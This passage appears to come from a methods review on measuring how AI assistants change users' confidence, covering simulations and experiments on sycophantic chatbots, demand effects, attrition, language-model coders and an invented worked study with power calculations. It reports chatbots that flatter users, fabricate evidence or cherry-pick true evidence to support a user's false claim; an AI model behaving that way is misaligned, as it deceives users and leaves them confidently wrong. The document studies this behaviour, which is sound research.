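3. The chatbot reports one piece. When it is impartial, it picks one at random and reports it truthfully. When it is sycophantic, it reports whatever most supports the claim the user has just stated, even if it has to make it up.
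4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, assuming that the chatbot is impartial.

The researchers varied how often the chatbot was sycophantic, ran 10,000 conversations at each level, and counted those in which the user became at least 99 per cent sure of the false claim. A user reaches that certainty only after hearing 12 more pieces of evidence for the false claim than for the true one. This happened in fewer than 1 per cent of conversations with a chatbot that was always impartial, and in half of those with one that was always sycophantic. Even when only a tenth of replies were sycophantic, the rate was significantly higher than with the impartial chatbot.

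Chandra and colleagues then prevented the chatbot from making anything up. This reduced the problem but did not remove it, because the chatbot could still choose which true evidence to report. If the user states the false claim, at least one of the two pieces of evidence will support it 64 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for a piece picked at random. So once a user is more than about 71 per cent sure of the false claim, an always sycophantic chatbot will report true evidence for it more often than not.

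Users also became sure of the false claim much less often in another version, where they knew the chatbot might be sycophantic and estimated how often from its replies. Their risk was still higher than with an impartial chatbot when between 10 and 50 per cent of replies were sycophantic, but it declined at higher levels because the sycophancy became obvious. When the chatbot could report only true evidence, these informed users found its bias harder to detect.

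The danger to informed users is small, however. A person who starts at 50 per cent and applies Bayes' rule with a correct understanding of her source has at most about a 1 in 99 chance of ever becoming 99 per cent sure of something false. For informed users, this limit applies to the average over all the levels of sycophancy they consider possible. The risk is much larger in the first simulation because those users are wrong about the chatbot.

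These results depend on several other assumptions. The user gets no information from anywhere else for 100 rounds and never asks for the case against her view. Every reply also counts as new, independent evidence, but a real chatbot may repeat the same argument in different words, which should not make an ideal reasoner more confident. Chandra and colleagues estimate from *SycEval* that 50 to 70 per cent of real chatbots' replies are sycophantic, although *SycEval* also counts some correct answers as sycophancy.

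The ideal reasoner isn't quite the upper limit on resistance that they describe, because someone who ignores everything a chatbot says can't be misled by it, even though that isn't ideal reasoning. People who give each reply less weight than Bayes' rule recommends would also take longer to become certain. The simulation shows that misplaced certainty doesn't require careless thinking, but it can't show how often real conversations produce it.

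### Comparing confidence with accuracy

Researchers can also check directly whether confidence rose in the right answers, without modeling what the assistant's replies were worth. Bo and colleagues did this with 24 undergraduates who were new to machine learning. Each student tried to fix two faulty programs, one with a chatbot told to affirm their beliefs and never correct them, and one with a chatbot without those instructions.

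Before and after using each chatbot, students rated 12 statements about the program from −100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). The researchers reversed the sign for false statements, so a positive score always meant a correct belief. They could then look separately at beliefs that had been correct and those that had been mistaken.

Neither chatbot significantly changed students' confidence in beliefs that were already correct. Students' mistaken beliefs moved towards the truth with the less sycophantic chatbot (p = .028) but did not change significantly with the sycophantic one (p = .77). Bo and colleagues say that sycophancy can "reinforce" misconceptions, but this result shows only that the sycophantic chatbot failed to correct them. Students who used it still did much worse at the task, achieving about 5 per cent of the possible improvement in the program's performance, compared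 with 49 per cent with the other chatbot. Of the 24 students who used the sycophantic chatbot, 17 did not notice the sycophancy.

The researchers estimated that average scores across all 12 statements were 21.6 points lower after students used the sycophantic chatbot. Their model also includes a 17.2-point term in the opposite direction for frequent AI users. If the model treats infrequent users as the baseline, as is usual, the gap was 21.6 points for them and only about 4 for frequent users. With 24 students, neither estimate is precise.

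A higher score on this measure doesn't always mean better calibration. A hypothetical student who is right about seven statements and wrong about five, with a confidence of 50 in each, has an average score of 8.3. If she becomes completely certain of all 12 beliefs, her score doubles to 16.7, although she has learned nothing and is now badly overconfident. The quadratic rule described earlier would penalise her for this.

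Unlike ordinary assistants, both chatbots also had help from a separate model, which had the solutions to the tasks and gave them the student's apparent misconceptions. This made the less sycophantic chatbot unusually good at correcting mistakes, so the gap between the two may be larger than between two commercial assistants. Since every student used a chatbot, the study can't measure what they would have learned alone.

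*AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) compared people's test scores with their own estimates of them. In the first of two studies, 246 Americans answered 20 logic problems from a law school admission test and had to consult ChatGPT on each. They got about 13 right on average, three more than people in an earlier study who had worked without AI, but they thought they had got about 17 right. The second study found the same pattern with 452 people. It added a group without AI and paid people for assessing themselves accurately.

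To find an unjustified rise in confidence, researchers have to compare how much people overestimate their scores with and without AI. An overestimate after using AI doesn't show that AI made people overconfident, because they might have overestimated by just as much without it. In an invented example, people working alone get 10 questions right and think they got 14, while people with AI get 13 right and think they got 17. Both groups overestimate by four. AI has raised confidence and accuracy by the same amount, so the rise is justified even though both groups are overconfident.

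Agreement may have had little to do with the overestimates. Participants could copy each problem into the chat with a button, so ChatGPT may often have answered without knowing what they thought. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) offers another explanation, that people judge their competence partly by the work they can see. With an assistant, a beginner can produce work that looks like an expert's, because the assistant supplies some of the competence. In Fernandes and colleagues' first study, people who knew more about the technical side of AI were more confident but judged their own scores less accurately.

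People sometimes underestimate themselves after using AI. In an experiment with 704 people, *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) compared participants' predictions with their scores on a final test. People who had used an ordinary AI assistant beat their predictions by 0.53 points, and people who had not used AI beat theirs by 0.93 points. The differences between the study's five groups were not statistically significant. Whether people overestimate or underestimate themselves may depend more on the test than on AI.

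### Opinions without a right answer

None of these checks works for opinions, because opinions have no accuracy to compare with confidence. One alternative is to ask whether an assistant changes people's views the way a fair and informed discussion would.

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses deliberative polls as its standard. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced reading material, and bring them together in small groups to discuss the issue and question experts who disagree. They then survey the citizens again. With this standard, people who disagree about the right policy can still agree on what counts as a fair way to change minds.

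The researchers took 65 policy proposals from four American polls between 2019 and 2023, on subjects such as taxes, voting, energy and chatbots. They randomly assigned 4,088 Americans to a topic and one of six AI models. Three-quarters discussed the proposals with the model, and the rest chatted with it about travel. Across the proposals, average opinions tended to move in the same direction after the policy discussions as they had in the polls (p = .02 for the political questions and .01 for those about chatbots). There was no such pattern among people who chatted about travel.

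This similarity in averages could hide agreement bias. As with attitudes to self-driving cars in Sun and Wang's study, an assistant that pushed people on both sides further towards their own view could leave the average unchanged and only make opinions more spread out.

Hewitt and colleagues found that the standard deviation of opinions rose by about 0.1 on an 11-point scale after people talked to the models, but fell by 0.13 in the polls. The gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the polls and hardly changed with the models. The researchers suggest sycophancy as a possible reason, but they did not test this, and the increase in spread was not significantly larger than in the travel group (p = .07).

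The researchers also raise several objections to their own standard. Someone has to choose the reading material for a deliberative poll, and no choice is completely neutral. The idea that this kind of discussion improves opinions comes from Western liberal democracy, and other traditions may not share it. Results also go out of date, which is why the researchers left out immigration. An assistant might inform people better than a poll does, and the comparison would then count against the assistant. Finally, even if assistant users and poll participants change their opinions in the same direction, they may do so for different reasons.

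Another problem is that people in a deliberative poll meet in groups, so some may change their views because of the social pressure that Asch and others studied. An assistant that matched the poll's results would then match the effects of that pressure as well as those of good arguments.

*DeliberationBench* compares what people think and not how sure they are, which is its main limitation for a study of confidence. Researchers could add ratings of certainty to future polls and conversations, but human discussion may be a poor standard for certainty. In Heath and Gonzalez's experiments, people who discussed sports predictions with others became more confident without becoming more accurate. If people gained as much certainty from an assistant as from a deliberative poll, both gains could be unjustified.

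## False effects and how to detect them

A study can record a rise in confidence that the assistant did not cause, even if the researchers chose good comparison groups. They can prevent some of these errors when they design the study, but can only estimate how large the others might be.

### Guessing what the researcher wants

Participants who guess that a study is about AI and confidence may raise their second rating to be helpful. A comparison group removes this demand effect only if its members are just as inclined to help. They may not be, because someone who just spent three minutes with a chatbot has a better idea of the study's purpose than someone who wrote notes.

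De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, deal with demand effects by creating them on purpose. They tell some participants that they expect people given these instructions to answer higher than normal, and tell others that they expect lower answers. The method assumes that, on average, people don't do the opposite of what the researchers say they expect, and that this open statement influences them at least as much as any hint in the study itself. If both assumptions hold, the average answer people would give without any wish to please the researchers lies between the two groups' averages.

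The invented figures below apply the method to a chat study. They are average rises in confidence in the starting answer.

| | Told that researchers expect lower ratings | Told nothing | Told that researchers expect higher ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the assistant | 11 | 14 | 16 |
| Wrote down reasons and read a text | 6 | 8 | 9 |

The ordinary estimate of the assistant's effect is 14 minus 8, or 6 points. In the worst case, demand effects raised the ratings of the assistant's users and lowered everyone else's, and the true effect is only 11 minus 9, or 2 points. In the opposite case, it is 16 minus 6, or 10 points. Demand effects could therefore explain much of the 6-point estimate, but not all of it.

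De Quidt and colleagues tested how much people change their answers to suit researchers, using about 19,000 people and eleven tasks, such as investing money or sharing it with a stranger. They told some people that they expected high answers and others that they expected low ones, and the two groups' averages differed by only 0.13 standard deviations. When they instead told people "You will do us a favor" by going higher or lower, the gap was about 0.6 standard deviations.

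A gap of 0.13 is small for many purposes, but Conlon and Schwardmann found that their ordinary chatbot raised certainty by only 0.12 to 0.14. If each group had a gap of 0.13, the range of possible effects would be 0.26 wide, because the uncertainties in the two groups add. With an estimate of 0.14 in the middle of that range, the true effect could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.27. None of the eleven tasks asked for a confidence rating, so the gap for confidence could be larger or smaller.

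Researchers can use the method without recruiting more people by repeating the confidence question at the end of a study with the statement added. When de Quidt and colleagues asked the same people twice, using the "favor" wording, the gaps between their answers were similar to those between separate groups. About 65 per cent of people moved in the requested direction, 30 per cent did not move, and 5 per cent moved the other way.

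Studies of surveys are more reassuring. *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (Mummolo and Peterson, 2018) repeated five well-known political science experiments with more than 12,000 people and told some of them the hypothesis beforehand. This did not make the results fit the hypothesis better. Offering some participants a $0.25 bonus for supporting the hypothesis increased one effect by 14 percentage points among workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, but did nothing in samples from a survey company.

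One reason may be that people weren't reading carefully, since many couldn't pick the hypothesis from a list even after being told what it was. The blog post *Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019) attributes a similar objection to a researcher named Sood. People who have to type messages to a chatbot are probably paying more attention, so demand effects may be larger in chat studies.

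Mummolo and Peterson also found that participants who had correctly guessed the purpose of an earlier experiment showed effects about 6 points larger in the next one, although this difference could be due to chance. They estimated that in the worst case, if demand effects caused all of the difference, the average effect would be 2 to 3 points too large on a 100-point scale. An error of that size would hardly matter for an effect of 20 points, but it would matter for Rathje and colleagues' validating chatbot, which raised certainty by only about 4 points.

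Experimenter demand is most likely to mislead when the true effect is zero. *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference* (Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues, 2024) tested what would happen if a dishonest researcher asked one group for higher answers as a favour and the other for lower ones. Even these requests did not remove or reverse three well-established effects in economics, but where there was no true effect, they could produce a false one in large online samples. The true effect might also be zero in a study testing whether bare agreement affects confidence.

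Other recent evidence mostly suggests that demand effects are small. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* had 2,254 participants. De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) conclude from a review, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, that good design is normally enough to deal with the problem. There is less evidence on whether asking for a rating beforehand distorts later answers. *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments* notes that an influential recommendation to ask both before and after rests on six experiments, all with convenience samples of fairly practised survey-takers.

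Many researchers ask participants at the end of a study what they thought it was about. The answers help researchers judge how obvious the purpose was, but comparing people who guessed it with those who didn't can mislead, because someone whose confidence jumped by 20 points may have guessed the purpose from noticing the jump. Mummolo and Peterson avoided this problem by using people's guesses about an earlier experiment.

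### Regression to the mean

Someone who gives an unusually low confidence rating will tend to give a higher one next time, even if nothing happens in between. The low rating was partly due to chance, and chance is unlikely to push the next rating as low. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

Its size depends on the test-retest correlation, which measures how closely two sets of ratings from the same people match when nobody has intervened. A correlation of 1 means that everyone keeps their place relative to the others, and 0 means that the first rating says nothing about the second. If the average and spread of the ratings stay the same, the expected second rating is

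average + correlation × (first rating − average)

If confidence averages 60 both times and the two measurements have a correlation of 0.7, people who start at 40 should average 46 the second time (60 + 0.7 × (−20)), and people who start at 90 should average 81.

If confidence rises among users who started low and falls among those who started high, a researcher who looked only at users could easily conclude that the assistant reassures hesitant people and makes overconfident ones more modest. A researcher who recruited only people whose confidence was below 50, because they seemed most likely to benefit, would see average confidence rise even if the assistant had no effect.

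Researchers can correct for regression to the mean by comparing assistant users with people in a comparison group who started at the same confidence level. If people who start at 40 rise to 52 with the assistant and to 46 in the comparison group, the assistant accounts for 6 of the 12 points. Researchers who want to study only hesitant people can also ask for two ratings before the conversation, use the first to choose participants, and measure change from the second. Most of the regression will then occur between the two ratings and won't be counted as change.

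### Ceilings and random answers

Someone who is already 95 per cent sure can gain only 5 points. If an ordinary assistant would raise confidence by 15 points and a sycophantic one by 30, a person who starts at 90 will end at 100 with either, and the measured difference between the two assistants will be zero.

Ceilings can also distort the comparison between right and wrong answers. People who are right usually start out more confident, so their confidence has less room to rise. An assistant that encouraged everyone equally could appear to raise confidence mainly in wrong answers.

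Many ratings at or near 100 are a warning sign. Researchers can avoid this by testing the questions on a small group first and dropping those that most people feel sure about. For very confident people, asking for odds can be more informative than asking for a percentage, because someone who expects to be wrong once in 100 times and someone who expects to be wrong once in 1,000 times would both give a rating of about 100 per cent.

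Random answers cause a different error, because they can make people look more moderate. Suppose people who favour a policy rate it 80 on average and people who oppose it rate it 20. A confusing conversation leads a fifth of each group to answer at random, with an average of 50. The two averages become 74 and 26, and the gap shrinks from 60 points to 48, although nobody has been persuaded of anything. (These figures are invented.)

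Random answers usually increase the spread within each group, whereas a small shift by everyone towards the middle does not. People who answer at random are also less accurate and less likely to give the same answer if asked again.

Conlon and Schwardmann considered whether noise explained why their chatbot brought choices closer together. Noise probably contributed in the three tasks with only two options, where someone who was leaning one way could hardly move any further. Replacing the choices in those tasks with ratings of how certain people were that one option was better reduced the estimated effect across all thirty tasks from 0.21 to 0.13 standard deviations. In the other tasks, the effect was not significantly related to how close people's choices were to the end of the scale. The chatbot also improved accuracy, which noise would not do, but accuracy can be measured only in tasks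 with a correct answer.

### People who leave before the end

Random assignment makes groups comparable at the start of a study, but they may not stay comparable if more people leave one group than another. People who find an assistant irritating or a question too hard may close the window before giving a final rating. If they were also the least confident, the average rating among those who remain will be too high.

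In the number puzzle from *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, the group that saw random sequences was missing 16.1 per cent of its final ratings, and the group whose sequences fitted their guesses was missing 1.8 per cent. The missing ratings can't explain the 66-point gap between the two groups' changes in confidence. Suppose everyone who left the first group would have gained 100 points, the most the scale allows, and everyone who left the second would have lost 100. On average, the first group's confidence would then have fallen by about 32 points and the second's would have risen by about 8, which still leaves a gap of 39 points.

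If 10 per cent of people leave each of two groups, their missing ratings could shift the difference between the groups' final averages by up to 20 points in total on a 100-point scale. Most effects on confidence are much smaller, so this worst-case calculation is usually too cautious to be useful.

A less extreme method is trimming. Suppose 100 people start in each group, and 95 finish in the first and 85 in the second. The 95 probably include about 10 people who would have left if they had been in the second group, but nobody knows which 10. Researchers can remove the 10 highest ratings from the first group and compare the averages, then put them back, remove the 10 lowest and compare again. Apart from sampling error, the effect on people who would have finished whichever group they were in lies between the two results. This assumes that being in the second group made some people leave but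 did not cause anyone to stay who would have left the first.

It is better to prevent the loss of ratings than to make up for it later. In Batista and Griffiths's study, people could give their final guess and leave before rating it. Asking for both on one page would have prevented some of the loss. The researchers had planned to exclude anyone with incomplete answers. Instead, they used a language model to recover missing answers from the conversations where possible, partly because the groups had lost different numbers of people.

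### Extra time and earlier conversations

A conversation gives people extra time to think, but correcting for this by adjusting for the minutes each person spent can create a false effect.

Suppose everyone who uses the assistant takes about three minutes to answer, while most people without it take one minute. The few who take three minutes without it are likely to be unusually unsure, so comparing them with the assistant users would make the assistant seem to raise confidence even if it had no effect. Researchers should instead give the comparison group a task that takes as long as the chat.

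Carry-over occurs when one person talks to several assistants and an earlier conversation affects a later one. An ordinary assistant may seem harsh after a flattering one, or people may learn to distrust both. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants were especially likely to compare their chatbots, because they knew the style might vary and had to say after each conversation whether they wanted the same chatbot again.

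If contrast between the chatbots had caused the ordinary one to bring choices together, the effect should have been larger later, when more people had used both. It was 0.18 standard deviations in the first five decisions and 0.24 in the last five, which is not a significant difference (p = 0.36). But the p-value implies a 95 per cent confidence interval for the change of about −0.07 to 0.18, so the effect could have doubled without the test detecting it.

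A cleaner check uses only each person's first decision, before carry-over is possible. With ten decisions per person, this discards nine-tenths of the data and makes the standard error roughly three times as large. Researchers who mainly want to know how assistants affect confidence may do better to recruit more people and give each person one assistant.

### Mistakes in coding the conversations

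Researchers increasingly use language models to judge whether an assistant agreed with someone or whether an answer was right. Batista and Griffiths used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to judge whether participants had found the rule, and they don't report checking its judgments against those of human coders. They had planned to use Claude Haiku 4.5 but switched because Gemini was cheaper and already available at their institution.

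Mistakes that are equally common in every group usually make real differences look smaller. Researchers can correct for them if they know how often the model accepts right answers and how often it accepts wrong ones:

true rate = (recorded rate − rate of accepting wrong answers) / (rate of accepting right answers − rate of accepting wrong answers)

The recorded rates of finding the rule were 29.5 per cent with random sequences and 5.9 per cent with the default chatbot. If, to use invented figures, the grading model accepted 95 per cent of right answers and 4 per cent of wrong ones, the true rates would be about 28 and 2 per cent, so the default chatbot would have done even worse than the paper reports.

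Mistakes that are more common in one group can create a false difference between groups. For example, a coder that treats a friendly tone as agreement would find more agreement in conversations with a warmer assistant, even if both assistants agreed with users equally often.

To detect whether a model's coding errors differ between assistants, researchers should have people code a random sample of conversations from every group and then calculate the model's error rate separately for each group. These coders shouldn't know which assistant was involved. The separate rates are needed because the model could match the human coders well overall but still be inaccurate for one assistant. Conlon and Schwardmann checked that their model's ratings tracked those of human coders both within each version of the chatbot and across versions.

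### Why a survey of users can't settle the question

Researchers could survey thousands of people about how often they use AI assistants and how confident they are in their decisions. The survey would cover real decisions, but people choose whether to use an assistant and what to ask it, and those choices are related to their confidence.

Suppose someone makes ten decisions. She is 80 per cent sure about five and makes those alone. She is 50 per cent sure about the other five, so she asks an assistant, which raises her confidence to 60 per cent. In a survey, she would appear 20 points less confident when she uses an assistant, although it raised her confidence every time. If she used it to polish emails about decisions she had already made, she could appear more confident when she uses it, even if it had no effect.

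There is evidence of selection both in which decisions people bring to a chatbot and in who uses AI regularly. Before each decision, Conlon and Schwardmann asked participants whether they would rather discuss it with a chatbot or save the conversation for a later task. People tended to want the chatbot for decisions where they later found it more useful. Participants who used AI at least weekly found the conversations 0.43 standard deviations more useful than the others did, and the chatbot moved them further from their initial leanings. Adjusting for age, education and general confidence would not remove such differences, because the same person may be sure of one decision and unsure of the next.

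Researchers can study everyday use without this problem by randomly encouraging it. They might give half of a group a free subscription and weekly reminders, then ask everyone about their recent decisions. Suppose the encouraged group uses an assistant for 70 per cent of its decisions and the other group for 40 per cent, and average confidence is 72 and 69. Encouragement changed whether people used an assistant in 30 per cent of decisions, so its effect in those decisions is 3 divided by 0.3, or 10 points. (These figures are invented.)

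The estimate could be wrong if the reminders also made people think harder about their decisions, or put some people off using an assistant. It also applies only to decisions where the reminders changed whether people used an assistant, so it doesn't cover people who would have asked one anyway.

Randomly delaying the assistant's replies can fill that gap. With participants' consent, an app could delay a small, randomly chosen share of its replies by ten minutes and ask people how sure they are of their current answer before the reply arrives. For the other replies, it would ask the same question afterward. Both sets of ratings would come from people who had chosen to seek help and typed out the problem, so the comparison would remove the effect of choosing when to ask and most of the effect of putting the problem into words.

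To tell whether information or agreement caused the change, researchers in either experiment would also need to randomly vary how often the assistant agreed. The app should never delay urgent questions, such as those about medical symptoms. Some people will open another assistant while they wait, which would make the effect look smaller than it is. The app should ask whether they did.

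## A worked study from sample size to conclusion

A single study can measure both the effect of using an assistant and the effect of the position it takes. The study described here and all its results are invented.

Each participant reads about one of twenty noisy cars and says whether the brake pads or a wheel bearing is at fault. A mechanic has already found the fault in each car, so the researchers can score every answer as right or wrong. None of the cars belongs to a participant, so the study won't lead anyone to drive with bad brakes. Participants rate how sure they are from 0 to 100, and the researchers then divide them at random into five equal groups.

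One group spends three minutes writing down its reasons, while the other four talk to an assistant for the same length of time. A coin toss decides which part the assistant blames, so its position matches the person's answer in two groups and opposes it in the other two. Within each pair, the assistant argues for its position in one group and only states it in the other ("I think it's the pads"). When it only states its position, it also asks people to explain their own view, so that they write about as much as everyone else. Everyone then rates their confidence in both their starting and final answers.

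### How many people the study needs

Suppose the researchers want to detect a difference of 0.14 standard deviations between two groups. Certainty rose by this much in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment when people talked with the ordinary chatbot about tasks that had a correct answer.

With *n* people in each group, the difference between two averages has a standard error of √(2/*n*) standard deviations. To be significant at the 5 per cent level, the observed difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, chance would push the observed one below the threshold half of the time. For an 80 per cent chance of a significant result (80 per cent power), the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in all. So

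0.14 = 2.8 × √(2/*n*), which gives *n* = 2 × (2.8/0.14)² = 800

Lehr's formula, a shortcut that appears in *Estimating sample sizes for binary, ordered categorical, and continuous outcomes*, divides 16 by the square of the difference, which gives 816.

The study needs fewer people if the analysis uses the confidence ratings from before the conversation. If these correlate at 0.6 with the later ratings, they predict 0.6², or 36 per cent, of the variance in them. An analysis of covariance, which is a regression that adjusts for starting confidence, removes that part and leaves 64 per cent. The study therefore needs 64 per cent as many people, or 512 per group. *A simple sample size formula for analysis of covariance* (Borm, Fransen and Lemmens, 2007) presents a method for such calculations.

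Subtracting the first rating from the second is less efficient. The variance of the change is 2 × (1 − 0.6), or 0.8 times the variance of a single rating, so the study would need 640 people per group. If the correlation were below 0.5, subtracting would require more people than ignoring the first rating.

Researchers who can recruit 800 people per group could use the adjustment to gain power instead. A rule in *A Rule of Thumb for the Power Gain due to Covariate Adjustment* (2023) multiplies power by one plus half the squared correlation, which here raises it from 80 to about 94 per cent. The rule is meant for fairly small correlations, but an exact calculation also gives 94 per cent.

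Both the 0.6 and the 0.14 are guesses. If the correlation turned out to be 0.4, the study would need 672 participants per group. Researchers can correct for this partway through by estimating the correlation without looking at who is in which group. *Blinded sample size recalculation in randomized controlled trials with analysis of covariance* (2025) proposes a method for doing this. In an HIV trial, the method cut the sample needed by up to a third compared with an unadjusted analysis.

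A wrong guess about the size of the effect matters much more. Conlon and Schwardmann's estimate has a standard error of 0.045, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.23. Detecting 0.05 would take about 4,000 people per group even with the adjustment.

The researchers also have to allow for people whose answers they can't use. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* excluded 65 of 486 people from one experiment for failing attention checks, looking things up or answering too fast. To end up with 512 people per group after similar losses, the researchers would have to recruit about 590 per group.

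### Why differences between differences need more

The researchers also want to know whether the assistant's position has more influence when it comes with reasons. They calculate the gap between the match and oppose groups with reasons and the same gap without reasons, then subtract one from the other.

This calculation uses four averages instead of two, and each adds its own chance error. With the same number of people in each group, the standard error is √2 times as large. A true difference of 0.14 would be only 1.98 standard errors from zero, and power would fall from 80 to 51 per cent, a result also given on the research methods blog Data Colada. Restoring power to 80 per cent would take 1,024 people in each of the four groups, or 4,096 in total, compared with a total of 1,024 in two groups for the simple difference.

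Differences between differences also tend to be smaller. If the gap is 0.14 with reasons and 0.07 without, the researchers need to detect a difference of 0.07. Halving the effect quadruples the required sample again, to 16,384 people, which is 16 times as many as for the simple difference. The blog post *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains the same multiple by comparing the interaction with the average effect across all four groups.

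The multiple depends on the pattern of results, and *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* distinguishes twelve patterns. If stating a position without reasons drove people away from it, producing a gap of −0.14, the researchers would be looking for a difference of 0.28 and would need only 256 people per group.

The invented study has 2,560 people, with 512 in each of five groups. It can detect a difference between differences only if the assistant's position has a fairly large effect.

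### The equation and the registered comparisons

Before collecting data, the researchers publish a time-stamped plan that includes this regression equation:

*Y* = *a* + *u*₁*R* + *u*₂*B* + *p*₁*RM* + *p*₂*BM* + *cS* + error

- *Y* is the change in a person's confidence. The researchers fit the equation once for the final answer and once for the starting answer.
- *R* is 1 if the assistant gave reasons and 0 otherwise. *B* is 1 if it gave a bare position and 0 otherwise. Both are 0 for people who wrote alone.
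- *M* is 1 if the assistant's position matched the person's answer and −1 if it opposed it.
- *S* is the person's starting confidence minus the average for all participants.

The coefficients *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the effects of using each kind of assistant compared with writing alone, averaged over match and oppose. The coefficients *p*₁ and *p*₂ are half the gap between match and oppose. For the starting answer, this half-gap measures how far the assistant pulled people towards its position.

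If the researchers coded opposition as 0 instead of −1, *u*₁ would become the effect of using an assistant that always opposes people. The blog post *most multifactor intervetions have interactions* (2020) gives an example in which coding the same data differently changes the coefficients or their standard errors.

Each participant judges one car, so the researchers can treat the ratings as independent. In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, each participant made ten decisions, and someone who is sure of one is likely to be sure of the next. To account for this, Conlon and Schwardmann clustered their standard errors by participant.

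The plan also includes five comparisons: *u*₁ and *u*₂ for the final answer, *p*₁ and *p*₂ for the starting answer, and the difference between *p*₁ and *p*₂. If each is tested at the 5 per cent level, the overall risk of a false positive can exceed 5 per cent. Testing each at 1 per cent would keep the overall risk to at most 5 per cent, but would raise the sample needed from 512 to about 760 per group.

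A study's conclusion can depend on which measure the researchers name in advance. One experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* compared having a conversation to seeing a one-line hint that only gave an answer. Among people who received feedback on their answers, the researchers tested whether an assistant's record of being right mattered more in conversation than with the hint. They found no significant difference in whether people switched answers, the measure they had registered (p = .566). The difference in how much people's confidence changed, which they had not registered for this test, was just significant (p = .049). Without the registration, they could have reported only the second result.

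The predictions should also be specific enough to be proved wrong. One clear hypothesis in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* is that confidence would rise more with confirming than with disconfirming examples. Another is that confirming examples would produce "similar or greater increases" compared with the default chatbot, which is hard to refute unless the researchers say how large a difference still counts as similar. In the invented study, the researchers register 3 points as the smallest effect on confidence they would care about.

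### The results

The average changes in confidence are as follows.

| Group | Starting answer | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote reasons alone | +2 | +2 |
| Assistant with reasons, match | +12 | +12 |
| Assistant with reasons, oppose | −10 | +6 |
| Bare position, match | +7 | +7 |
| Bare position, oppose | −3 | −1 |

The two columns differ only where people switched answers. Suppose average confidence was 70 per cent at the start. Among people whose assistant opposed them with reasons, a quarter switched and were 82 per cent sure of their new answer, so they were 18 per cent sure of their old one. The rest kept their answer and were 74 per cent sure of it. The group's average confidence was therefore 60 per cent in the starting answer and 76 per cent in the final one.

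To find the effect of use, the researchers average the match and oppose values in the final-answer column and subtract the change from writing alone. The effect is (12 + 6)/2 − 2, or 7 points, with reasons and (7 − 1)/2 − 2, or 1 point, with a bare position. They calculate the pull from the starting-answer column. It is (12 + 10)/2, or 11 points, with reasons and (7 + 3)/2, or 5 points, with a bare position.

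The next table assumes that ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, or 16 after adjusting for starting confidence.

| Comparison | Estimate | Standard error | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of use, with reasons | 7 | 0.87 | 5.3 to 8.7 |
| Effect of use, bare position | 1 | 0.87 | −0.7 to 2.7 |
| Pull, with reasons | 11 | 0.50 | 10.0 to 12.0 |
| Pull, bare position | 5 | 0.50 | 4.0 to 6.0 |
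| Difference between the pulls | 6 | 0.71 | 4.6 to 7.4 |

In practice, people who switch would spread out the starting-answer ratings in the opposed groups. If the standard deviation in those groups were 32 instead of 16, the standard error of each pull would rise to about 0.8, which would not change any conclusion here.

Using the assistant that gave reasons made people more confident in their final answer than writing their reasons alone did. The assistant that gave only its position had little effect on average, and the interval excludes the 3-point effect that the researchers had said would matter. But this average combines two opposite effects on confidence in the starting answer. Compared with writing alone, that confidence rose by 5 points when the assistant's position matched the starting answer and fell by 5 points when it opposed it.

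The average effect of use on confidence in the starting answer is −1 with reasons and 0 without. A researcher who looked only at these averages would think the assistant had no effect, although its reasons and position together had shifted people's confidence by 11 points.

None of the rise after a bare match was justified, because a coin toss had chosen the assistant's position.

### Why an equal split is not ordinary use

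The 7-point effect of use comes from an assistant that opposes half of its users. Ordinary assistants agree with their users more often. In Naveed and Fain's benchmark of opinion questions, the ordinary model agreed about 72 per cent of the time, and the strongly sycophantic version about 90 per cent.

The researchers can estimate what would happen at these rates by giving the match group more weight. The table shows the results for the assistant that gave reasons, again after subtracting the 2 points that came from writing alone.

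| Share of users the assistant matches | Effect on confidence in the starting answer | Effect on confidence in the final answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1 | +7 |
| 72% | +4 | +8 |
| 90% | +8 | +9 |

The effect on confidence in the starting answer changes much more than the effect on confidence in the final answer, because people can become confident in a different answer when the assistant disagrees with them.

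Even the reweighted figures are not a good estimate of ordinary use. The people an ordinary assistant agrees with may have better arguments or more confidence to begin with. An ordinary assistant may also start by opposing someone and end by agreeing, whereas the assistant in the invented study has to hold its position. When Naveed and Fain repeatedly challenged their models on factual questions, the ordinary model was right 59.6 per cent of the time, compared with 81.9 per cent for the version told to judge claims on their merits.

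To measure the effect of ordinary use, the researchers would need a sixth group that talks to an ordinary assistant. The equal split is still better for measuring the pull.

### A week later

After a week, participants fill in a form on a separate website. They read that the assistant will never see their answers and that a coin toss decided which part the assistant blamed. They then see their starting answer and report how sure of it they are now. The pull has fallen from 11 to 8 points with reasons, and from 5 to 1 without them.

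If about 410 people in each group return, and the later ratings correlate with the first ones as strongly as before, the interval for the bare position runs from −0.1 to 2.1. That includes zero, so its influence may have disappeared. The interval for the position with reasons runs from 6.9 to 9.1, so most of its influence remains.

This suggests that the assistant's reasons persuaded people, while its bare position worked mainly through conformity.

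However, the researchers can't tell from the form whether people had followed the bare position as evidence or given in to pressure, because the form removed both reasons at once. To separate the two, they could have varied whether the assistant in the original conversation would see people's ratings. The week's delay could also explain the fall, because some people will have forgotten which part the assistant blamed. To check this, the researchers could tell a random half of returning participants about the coin toss only after they rate their confidence. With 205 people per half in each group, the researchers would have 80 per cent power to detect whether disclosure reduced the pull by about 3 points.

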